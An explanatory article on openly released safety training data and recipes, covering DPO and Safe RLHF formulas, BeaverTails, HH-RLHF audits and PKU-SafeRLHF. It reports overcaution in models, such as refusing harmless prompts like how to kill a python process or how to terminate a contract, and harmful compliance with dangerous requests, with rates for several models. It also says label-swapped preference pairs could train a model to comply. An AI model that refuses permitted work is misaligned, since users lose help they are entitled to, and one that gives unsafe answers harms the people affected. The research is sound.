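# Openly released safety training datasets and post-training recipes

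## What developers release when they publish safety training

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model will continue a request for poison as readily as one for a bread recipe. Post-training turns it into an assistant with particular behaviour. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the assistant to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

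Most developers don't release their safety training materials. Many publish the weights, the numerical parameters of the finished model, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A few also publish the training examples, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The main releases of these materials come from Peking University, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle) and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Outsiders can sometimes use them to find out why a model refuses one request and answers another, whereas the weights and a reported safety score show only that it does so.

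### How post-training produces a refusal

Post-training usually starts with supervised finetuning, followed by preference training and then reinforcement learning. OpenAI set this pattern with InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

In supervised finetuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. To train for safety, the developer adds examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal.

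Writing good responses is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. Preference training uses that judgement. Its raw material is the preference pair, two responses to one prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected. InstructGPT's developers used comparisons like these to train a reward model, a separate network that scores how good a response is (Safe RLHF, from Peking University, adds a cost model that scores harm). The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective in its general form:

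$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $r$ the reward. The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. Without it, the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, which in safety training would most likely be a stock refusal.

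Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the model that maximises this objective has a known form: multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for $r$ gives the reward that any model implies. It is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for the response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which training drives down:

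$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected response is $y_l$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

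Suppose a prompt asks how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught. The chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is a working plan. Partway through training, the refusal is about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model (a log-ratio of +1), and the plan is about 0.37 times as likely (a log-ratio of −1), so the margin between them is 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss uses $\sigma(0.1\times 2)=\sigma(0.2)$, which is about 0.55, up from 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin was zero. Although the odds of refusal against compliance have risen more than sevenfold, DPO's update on this pair is still almost as strong as it was at the start. The margin would have to grow to about 22 for the value to reach 0.9.

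The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. A margin of 2 can also arise when both become less likely, if the plan's likelihood falls further than the refusal's. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the model refuses more often, and someone has to test the model to find out.

The formula also has no term for harm. If the prompt is a harmless question, with the helpful answer marked as chosen and the refusal as rejected, the same formula trains the model to refuse less. Which requests a model learns to refuse depends heavily on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and someone who has only the formula and the finished model cannot see those pairs.

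*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), Ai2's post-training recipe, replaced the reward model in the last stage with a check. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a reward only when the check confirms the answer, so it suits mathematics or instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The RLVR datasets cover those skills and contain no safety set, but the stage updates the same weights that produce refusals, so it can change refusals as a side effect. Ai2's later Olmo 3 keeps the order of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLVR, according to *Olmo 3*, the Interconnects newsletter post announcing the release. Other developers no longer follow this order. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning and then multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which several teacher models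 correct text that the student model has written.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Harmful compliance is answering a harmful request with unsafe content. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program that starts with the same five words as a question about killing a snake. Strengthening a model's refusals of real threats can make it refuse questions like this too.

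A score that counted only harmful compliance would give full marks to a model that refused everything. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured both rates for 21 open-weight models. Five of them, on a benchmark called OR-Bench, show how far the rates can come apart:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
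| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refuses two in five harmless prompts and still gives unsafe answers to more than a tenth of harmful ones. Qwen does well on both measures, so a model can be cautious about harmful requests without losing much helpfulness. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.032), but the individual cases deserve more weight because 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

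Some researchers combine both failures into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. A single score makes methods easy to rank, but it can overrate a useless model. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything scores 0.67, because it refuses all the harmful requests and half its refusals are justified. Separate rates for the two failures would show that it also refuses every harmless prompt.

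### The parts of a release

Releases described as "open" can include very different things. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) has separate entries for weights, training code, documentation and data, and it lists the base model's training data separately from the data used to train the version people use. Six items matter for safety training.

| Item | Question it lets an outsider answer |
|---|---|
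| Final weights | How does the finished model behave on new prompts, what happens inside it, and how does further finetuning change it? |
| Description of the data | What did the developer mean to teach, and from which sources? |
| The data | Which requests did the examples refuse, are the labels sound, and do any examples overlap with the safety tests? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | At which stage did a behaviour appear or fade? |
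| Training code | Does the stated procedure produce the reported model? |
| Evaluation code | How did the developer compute the safety score, and does it come out the same again? |

Researchers can do a lot with a model's weights alone. Al Hasan and Biswas used only weights to collect more than 7.1 million responses, which revealed problems that developers' headline scores would not show. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Researchers with the weights can also read the model's internal activations or finetune it for a new purpose. Tülu 3 started from the weights of Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not published.

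Released weights alone cannot show what causes a model's safety behaviour. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable across generations of a model family, and they suggest that post-training shapes safety behaviour more than architecture does. They may well be right, but the differences between families were not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 for over-refusal, 0.14 for harmful compliance), and successive models from one company can share pre-training data and filtering practices as well as post-training aims. More prompting cannot separate these explanations, so researchers would need to retrain a model with one of these factors changed.

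A description of the training data discloses more than weights alone but less than the data itself. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework asks for the training data "or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it". A reader can learn from such an account that a developer included adversarial prompts, but not whether a particular test question was among them. Lambert and colleagues compared their training prompts with their tests, looking for shared runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and cut 5.4% of one chat dataset because it overlapped with the safety tests. Anyone with the data can repeat that search. Interconnects points to odd reinforcement learning results on Alibaba's Qwen models that suggest mathematics test questions leaked into training, but nobody outside Alibaba can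 check the data to confirm this.

Checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training, show when a behaviour appeared. Lambert and colleagues released one after each stage. The safety average of their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 at the end, a drop that the final weights alone would not have revealed. The reward implied by DPO is a ratio between the probabilities two models assign to a response, so a researcher with the checkpoints from before and after DPO can also compute, for any prompt, how much that stage raised or lowered the probability of a given refusal.

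Without the original training code, an experiment can go wrong without anyone noticing. While working on Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that their own software produced worse models than other software did. They traced most of the gap to the way a widely used library averaged errors. Depending on how it split up a batch of examples, the library gave equal weight either to every token or to every example. In the second case, each token in a short response counted for more than each token in a long one. Because refusals are often short, this difference alone could lead two teams to get different models from identical safety data.

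Evaluation code matters because a safety score depends on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response, and the two largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. Readers therefore learn little from a published rate of harmful compliance unless they know which judge produced it and with what instructions.

### Rerunning, auditing and changing one ingredient

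People who call a release "reproducible" may have different work in mind. Three aims recur in research on open safety training, and each requires different materials.

To rerun a recipe, which means following the developer's steps to see whether they produce the reported model, one needs the starting model, the data, the training code with its settings, and the evaluation code. It also takes hardware, though less than one might expect. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used 32 GPUs for six hours for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and 64 GPUs for 50 hours for the 70-billion-parameter version. A rerun will not match the original results exactly. Lambert and colleagues repeated the larger SFT run with three random seeds, which change chance details such as the order of the examples, and the average test score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

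Auditing the data means reading, searching and counting the examples. It requires the data but no GPUs, so it is open to far more people. An audit can find mislabelled examples, missing kinds of harm or refusals of innocent questions. It can't show that any of these changed the model, because a few bad examples among hundreds of thousands may have had no effect.

To measure the effect of one ingredient, a researcher changes it, keeps the rest of the recipe fixed, trains again and compares the results. They might remove the safety examples or swap the preference pairs. This is the most demanding aim because it needs everything a rerun needs and at least two runs. It should have several runs with each version of the recipe, because results vary between seeds and a difference of a point or two between two single runs of a large model could easily be luck.

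### How many developers release the data

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by having visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that no developer had released the post-training data for any model in Arena's top 50.

The 2024 observation that no model in the top 50 had released its post-training data very probably still holds two years later. In the ranking of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models, with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 124th, Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct at 257th and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at 311th. A version from earlier in the autumn, which also gave licences, had 44 proprietary models in the top 50. The other six had open weights and came from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Surveys of the field make it unlikely that any of those six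 was released with its post-training data. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, found releases of data and methods "much rarer" than releases of weights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) put DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta in the bottom half of companies for transparency, even though they release open weights. In August 2026 James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Stanford HAI that almost every lab, American or Chinese, was releasing no more than weights.

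Developers of lower-ranked models have started to release more. NVIDIA published training data, recipes and reinforcement learning environments along with the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, as deeplearning.ai reported in *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Olmo 3 is more open still. Its 7-billion-parameter Think model scores 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Leaderboard*, with full marks for access to post-training data. It loses points only for data licences that require attribution. Still, researchers can run complete experiments only on models that rank well below the ones Arena's voters like best, so they have to justify any assumption that their results carry over to stronger models.

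Ai2 has made the fullest case for releasing everything. Its *Olmo 3* announcement describes opening the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create and modify a model. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that researchers need the evidence behind a model to reproduce results, investigate behaviour and assess safety claims, and "trust comes from allowing independent researchers to examine the evidence" instead of relying on a developer's assurances. The second is that universities and small laboratories cannot build these materials from scratch, so without open releases a few companies decide the direction of the field.

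Ai2 supports this argument by citing outside studies that used its models. One, by Arb Research and several universities, used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Others examined demographic bias in clinical uses, whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on, and how models reason about drug names. Ai2 says a fully open model was essential to all of them. The claim is strongest for the benchmark study, which could not have been done without the data. None of the studies is about refusals, so they support the general argument better than the specific one about safety training.

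Developers also have reasons to withhold data. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that competition and safety can both hinder disclosure, and that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. In safety data, preference pairs that teach refusal often include the harmful answer as the rejected response, so anyone who downloads them can swap the labels and train a model to comply. But anyone with a model's weights can already finetune away its refusals using their own examples, so published pairs probably save an attacker some effort without giving them a new ability.

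## The BeaverTails dataset and its human labels for harm and helpfulness

BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers that Peking University released in 2023 for training and testing safer language models. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Many of the questions came from data that the AI company Anthropic had published a year earlier. Problems that researchers later found in Anthropic's labels help explain why two rankings are worth the extra work.

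### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

In 2022, Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Nearly three-quarters of the data is the helpful portion, for which crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless portion, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies, which became the rejected response. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied conversations.

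In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the harmless portion by hand. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen responses into them. Only 11.8% refused the request or explained why it was harmful, as one would hope. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer: it misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense. For example, when one user asked for a list of perverse words, the assistant replied with a placeholder that read "one of the words from the list". The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse.

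Crowdworkers had to pick one reply even when both were bad, so "chosen" means only that a reply was better than the other. DPO can't correct for this because it trains the model to favor the chosen reply over the rejected one, whether or not the chosen reply is good.

The audit's own labels are rough. One person labelled most of the conversations, and only once. When Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 400 of them again, the two rounds had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall share of each label barely changed, so the overall results are more reliable than any single label. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) had already reproduced an example of harmful content labelled harmless from Anthropic's related red-teaming transcripts, which record people deliberately attacking a model.

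To see what models learn from such labels, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no extensive safety training. They put each model through SFT and DPO on three versions of the data, then tested the results on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that look risky and 200 unsafe ones. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, then the share of unsafe prompts it refused.

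| Model | Helpful portion only | All data | All data except prompts with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.10% / 0.08% | 33.74% / 61.24% | 23.18% / 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08% / 1.40% | 16.00% / 44.24% | 17.17% / 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.13% / 0.98% | 25.95% / 62.54% | 21.41% / 59.30% |

Training on the harmless portion clearly makes models refuse more, but the refusal count came from a search for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", which confused models also produce. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on all the data, against 0.1% after training on the helpful portion alone. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on all the data replied that it didn't understand the question. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore comes from models imitating the failed answers that crowdworkers had preferred. A tester with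 only the weights could have noticed the odd apologies but would have had to guess their source.

The data may also explain why the models treat groups differently. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless portion, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful portion. After training on all the data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe test prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those with the word "older". Removing prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, about 4% of the training data, lowered its refusals for almost every term. But GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the change is a general drop in refusals. Pythia's over-refusal on XSTest didn't improve.

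Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite HH-RLHF and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a fully helpful model would explain how to kill someone. But a refusal to explain contracts doesn't come from that conflict. In these experiments, it more likely comes from bad training examples, which a developer could remove.

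### How Peking University built BeaverTails

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with more than 28,000 adversarial prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts and a collection for testing Chinese language models. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where a question was too short to make sense. They then had Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety training, write several answers to each question, using a high temperature of 1.5 to make the wording more random so that the answers would differ. The answers in the first version of the dataset averaged 61 words.

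About 70 annotators then checked each answer against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
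- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

An answer counts as safe only if none of the harm categories applies. Annotators judge each answer together with its question, so a good rebuttal to a racist question is safe, while the answer "I agree!" to the same question is not. A filter that looks for toxic words would misclassify both cases.

Next, annotators saw all the answers to one question, along with their safety labels, and ranked them twice. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one, and safe answers that offered advice or explained the law above bare refusals. For the helpfulness ranking, they were told to ignore law and morality and judge only whether the answer gave the questioner what they wanted. A detailed plan for a crime therefore ranks high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

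Ji and colleagues first tried to collect the safety judgement and both rankings in one go. They rejected every batch for two weeks, mostly because annotators disagreed with them about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like. Breaking the safety judgement into 14 yes-or-no questions raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%. To join, annotators had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a qualifying test. The labels are best understood as a careful application of one team's rules, and are much weaker evidence of what 70 people would independently call harmful.

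Ji and colleagues published their labeling rules, some of which are surprising. One sample answer falsely claims that Ukraine elected a president on January 6th, 2021. The guide classifies it as safe because the error doesn't touch on safety, law or morality. The violence category includes arson, incitement to crime and encouraging people to join demonstrations. A developer who trains on these labels adopts such choices too, and may want to relabel some answers.

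The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, but only 99,734 are unique because several annotators labelled each pair. It covers 16,851 prompts and has 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time. BeaverTails is therefore much better evidence of whether an answer is harmful than of which of two answers is less harmful.

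### One label or two

Suppose somebody asks how to get into a cinema without paying. Answer A suggests slipping in through the exit as the previous audience leaves. Answer B points out that this is a kind of theft and recommends the cheap weekday showings. Answer C reads "Sorry, I don't understand."

With a single preference label, an annotator comparing A and C has to weigh harm against usefulness and can record only the result. If they choose C, a model trained on that pair learns to prefer feigned confusion, and nobody can later tell from the label why they chose it. Under the BeaverTails rules, an annotator could reasonably rank the responses A, B, C for helpfulness and B, C, A for harmlessness. C still ranks above A on harmlessness, but it ranks last on helpfulness and below B on both, so a developer can see that C isn't the answer to aim for.

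Ji and colleagues tested whether ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately makes a difference in practice. They had annotators rank answers on a mixture of the two and trained one version of Alpaca-7B on the result. GPT-4 rated its answers above the original model's 65.07% of the time for helpfulness and 68.64% for harmlessness. For a version trained on separate rankings, the figures were 85.57% and 82.57%. However, that version also used a different training algorithm, Safe RLHF, which is designed for separate rankings, so the labels may explain only part of the improvement.

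### PKU-SafeRLHF and its severity labels

The same group later released *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, 19 categories of harm and 166,800 preference comparisons. One Alpaca model wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and a model without safety training wrote another 14%. Smaller Alpaca models wrote the answers, and 28 people labelled the data with the help of AI.

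The main addition is a severity level for each unsafe pair. Minor harm is short-lived, affects individuals and needs no outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires the authorities or a professional. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair. HH-RLHF has no severity levels. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some of its crowdworkers tried to provoke the model with questions about alphabet soup and others with questions about violent crime, and the dataset gives these questions equal weight.

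Ji and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF labels to train a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It caught 94% of unsafe pairs, but it assigned the right severity level to only 47% of minor cases and 64% of severe ones, compared with 85% of moderate ones. Developers can use it to block harmful answers, but relying on it to decide how strongly to react is riskier.

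PKU-SafeRLHF also has both kinds of preference label for the same answers, so the group could compare them again. Across three Alpaca models, separate preferences raised the win rate by 3 to 6 percentage points for helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points for harmlessness. As in the BeaverTails experiment, the algorithm changed along with the labels. These gains are far smaller than the 20 and 14 points in that experiment, so a well-made single label may be nearly as good.

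### What outsiders found in Peking University's data

Chehbouni and colleagues also estimated that 19% of the harmless conversations in BeaverTails were unhelpful, using a classifier trained on their hand-labelled Anthropic conversations. The figure is approximate because the classifier was right on only 79% of the unhelpful class in Anthropic's data, and the Alpaca answers in BeaverTails may fail in different ways. The audit also swaps the dataset's harmful and harmless shares, giving 55% as harmless when the published figure is 44.64%.

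Still, BeaverTails has a much smaller share of unhelpful responses than Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where 79% of the non-harmful responses in the audited sample were unhelpful. No plausible classifier error would close that gap. Ji and colleagues at Peking University had also noticed some poor answers in BeaverTails. They attributed its garbled text to the high sampling temperature, and report that PKU-SafeRLHF has 32% less garbled or unclear content.

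In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to find preference pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. It judged 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. It rated 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs passed.

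Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted", and they give an example in which the chosen response helps someone hide a licence plate and the rejected one doesn't. Their totals suggest that such cases are rare. With a little arithmetic, the published percentages give the full breakdown:

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
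| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the label prefers the worse answer. In most of the dataset's pairs, both answers are bad and the label correctly marks the less bad one. HH-RLHF has a high share of safe pairs because its single-turn set includes many pairs from the helpful portion, where people asked about things like cooking and both answers were safe. The single-turn set must include these pairs because it is larger than the whole harmless portion.

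The annotators probably made far fewer mistakes than the headline figures suggest. The risk arises when developers assume that "chosen" means "safe" and train directly on the pairs with DPO. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, could also be wrong. It labeled 100 of 200 model responses unsafe, while two of the researchers rated 112 of them unsafe. The difference is modest, but the responses came from safety benchmarks, not from the two datasets.

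### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BeaverTails to build guard models. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple used the 30,207-pair version to train and test detectors of unsafe responses. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random unsafe response a higher risk score than a random safe one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.57, barely better than chance, when simply asked to judge the responses. Detectors built on the same model and trained on the labels scored between 0.90 and 0.93. They probably improved partly by recognizing harm better and partly by learning the Peking University labeling rules, because the training and test labels follow the same guide.

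Other teams keep the text but replace the labels. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) pairs unsafe answers from BeaverTails with safe answers to the same question, which a model learns from as corrections. From the Safe RLHF data it keeps only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which avoids the problem of pairs with two bad answers. It then relabels the harms because its criteria differ from the original ones. *SGM* (2025) uses BeaverTails-V, a successor with images, and keeps only the images from the least safe examples. These adaptations were possible because Peking University released the data itself and not only a guard model trained on it.

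Open data also lets readers catch mistakes in later work. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, say they trained for harmlessness on 27,186 safe pairs from the smaller BeaverTails dataset. But only 42.68% of that dataset's 30,207 pairs, about 12,900, are labeled safe. The number 27,186 is nine-tenths of the total, so it looks like the training portion of an ordinary split into training and test data. If so, annotators had marked more than half of the answers in the harmlessness training set unsafe.

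### The risk of publishing harmful answers

More than half of the labels in BeaverTails mark an answer as unsafe, and the helpfulness ranking puts the most useful of those answers first. An attacker could use this ranking to choose examples for training a model to comply with harmful requests. Ji and colleagues at Peking University acknowledge that the same data "could theoretically be used to train AI assistants in a harmful or malicious manner", and they condemn such use.

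The best argument for publishing the harmful answers is that the data loses most of its value without them. Developers need them to train guard models and to serve as the rejected responses in safety preference pairs. Auditors need them too. If Anthropic had published only the good conversations, no outsider could have found that 43.7% of a sample of its "harmless" responses were harmful.

BeaverTails probably adds little danger, because attackers can use their own examples and a weak model from 2023 wrote the dataset's answers, most of which are only a few sentences long. This argument would be much weaker for a dataset of detailed harmful answers from one of today's best models.

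Restrictions on use do less to prevent misuse. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both carry a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The licence may deter a company with a legal department, but it won't stop an anonymous attacker. It also keeps law-abiding companies from training their products on the data. Gated access, where people must identify themselves and accept terms before downloading a dataset, would discourage casual misuse and leave a record of who has a copy. The BeaverTails paper doesn't mention gated access. Gating also stops working once people share copies elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues have already published their filtered mixture of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as a new dataset, and by design every pair in it contains an unsafe answer.

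## Safe RLHF and its separate reward and cost models

Every BeaverTails answer has a safety label and a place in two rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method from the same Peking University group that uses all three. The method turns the helpfulness rankings into a reward to maximise, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels into a cost to keep under a limit. The group also released the models that compute the reward and the cost. Other researchers now use these models to measure safety, and several have argued that the limit on cost is too loose.

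### Two scoring models

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and training drives down this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that annotators found more helpful and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it.

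That is harmless for a reward, because the language model only needs to know which answers score higher. A limit on cost needs a fixed zero, so the cost model's loss has an extra term for the safety labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_a)-C(x,y_b)\big)\big]-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(x,y_a)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(x,y_b)\big)\big]$$

This time $y_a$ is the more harmful answer and $y_b$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers, and the second pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret the second term as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe.

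Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe answer to the same prompt has a cost of −1. The comparison contributes about 0.05 to the loss, and the two labels contribute 0.44. If both costs were 5 points higher, the comparison would still contribute 0.05, but the labels would contribute about 4.02, nearly all of it because the safe answer would have a cost of 4.

The comparisons matter too. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier as the source of costs, harmlessness improved much less.

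### Maximising reward under a limit on cost

Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward at which every possible answer has a cost of zero or less. Training can't check every possible answer, so they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0,\qquad J_R=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d$$

The averages cover the training prompts and the language model's answers to them, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The developer chooses $d$. With $d=3$, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower, which leaves some margin.

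A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, joins the reward and the limit in one expression:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalised. For any given $\lambda$, the best language model is the one with the highest average $R-\lambda C$. The inner maximisation raises $\lambda$ if that model breaks the limit, which makes $J_C$ positive, and lowers $\lambda$ towards zero if the model is within the limit, which makes $J_C$ negative. At the solution, either the average cost equals the limit or $\lambda$ is zero because the limit doesn't affect which model is best.

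### Two updates of the multiplier

In practice, training alternates between the language model and the price. Dai and colleagues update the price with this rule:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ responds to the costs, and a moving average of recent costs approximates $J_C$. Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive.

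With $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.1$, $d=0$ and an average cost of 0.5, the answers are slightly too harmful. The logarithm of $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises by $0.1\times1\times0.5=0.05$, so the new $\lambda$ is $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05.

Now suppose the language model improves and the average cost drops to −0.8. The logarithm of $\lambda$ changes by $0.1\times1.05\times(-0.8)$, or about −0.084, from 0.05 to −0.034, so the new $\lambda$ is about 0.97.

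These changes alter the relative weights of reward and cost in the next training step. Dai and colleagues divide each step by $1+\lambda$ so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't also make the steps larger. Reward therefore has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Both weights start at 50%. After the first update, cost has a weight of 51%, so training penalizes harmful answers slightly more. After the second, it has a weight of 49%, so training favors helpfulness slightly more. Hundreds of updates in the same direction would change the weights much more.

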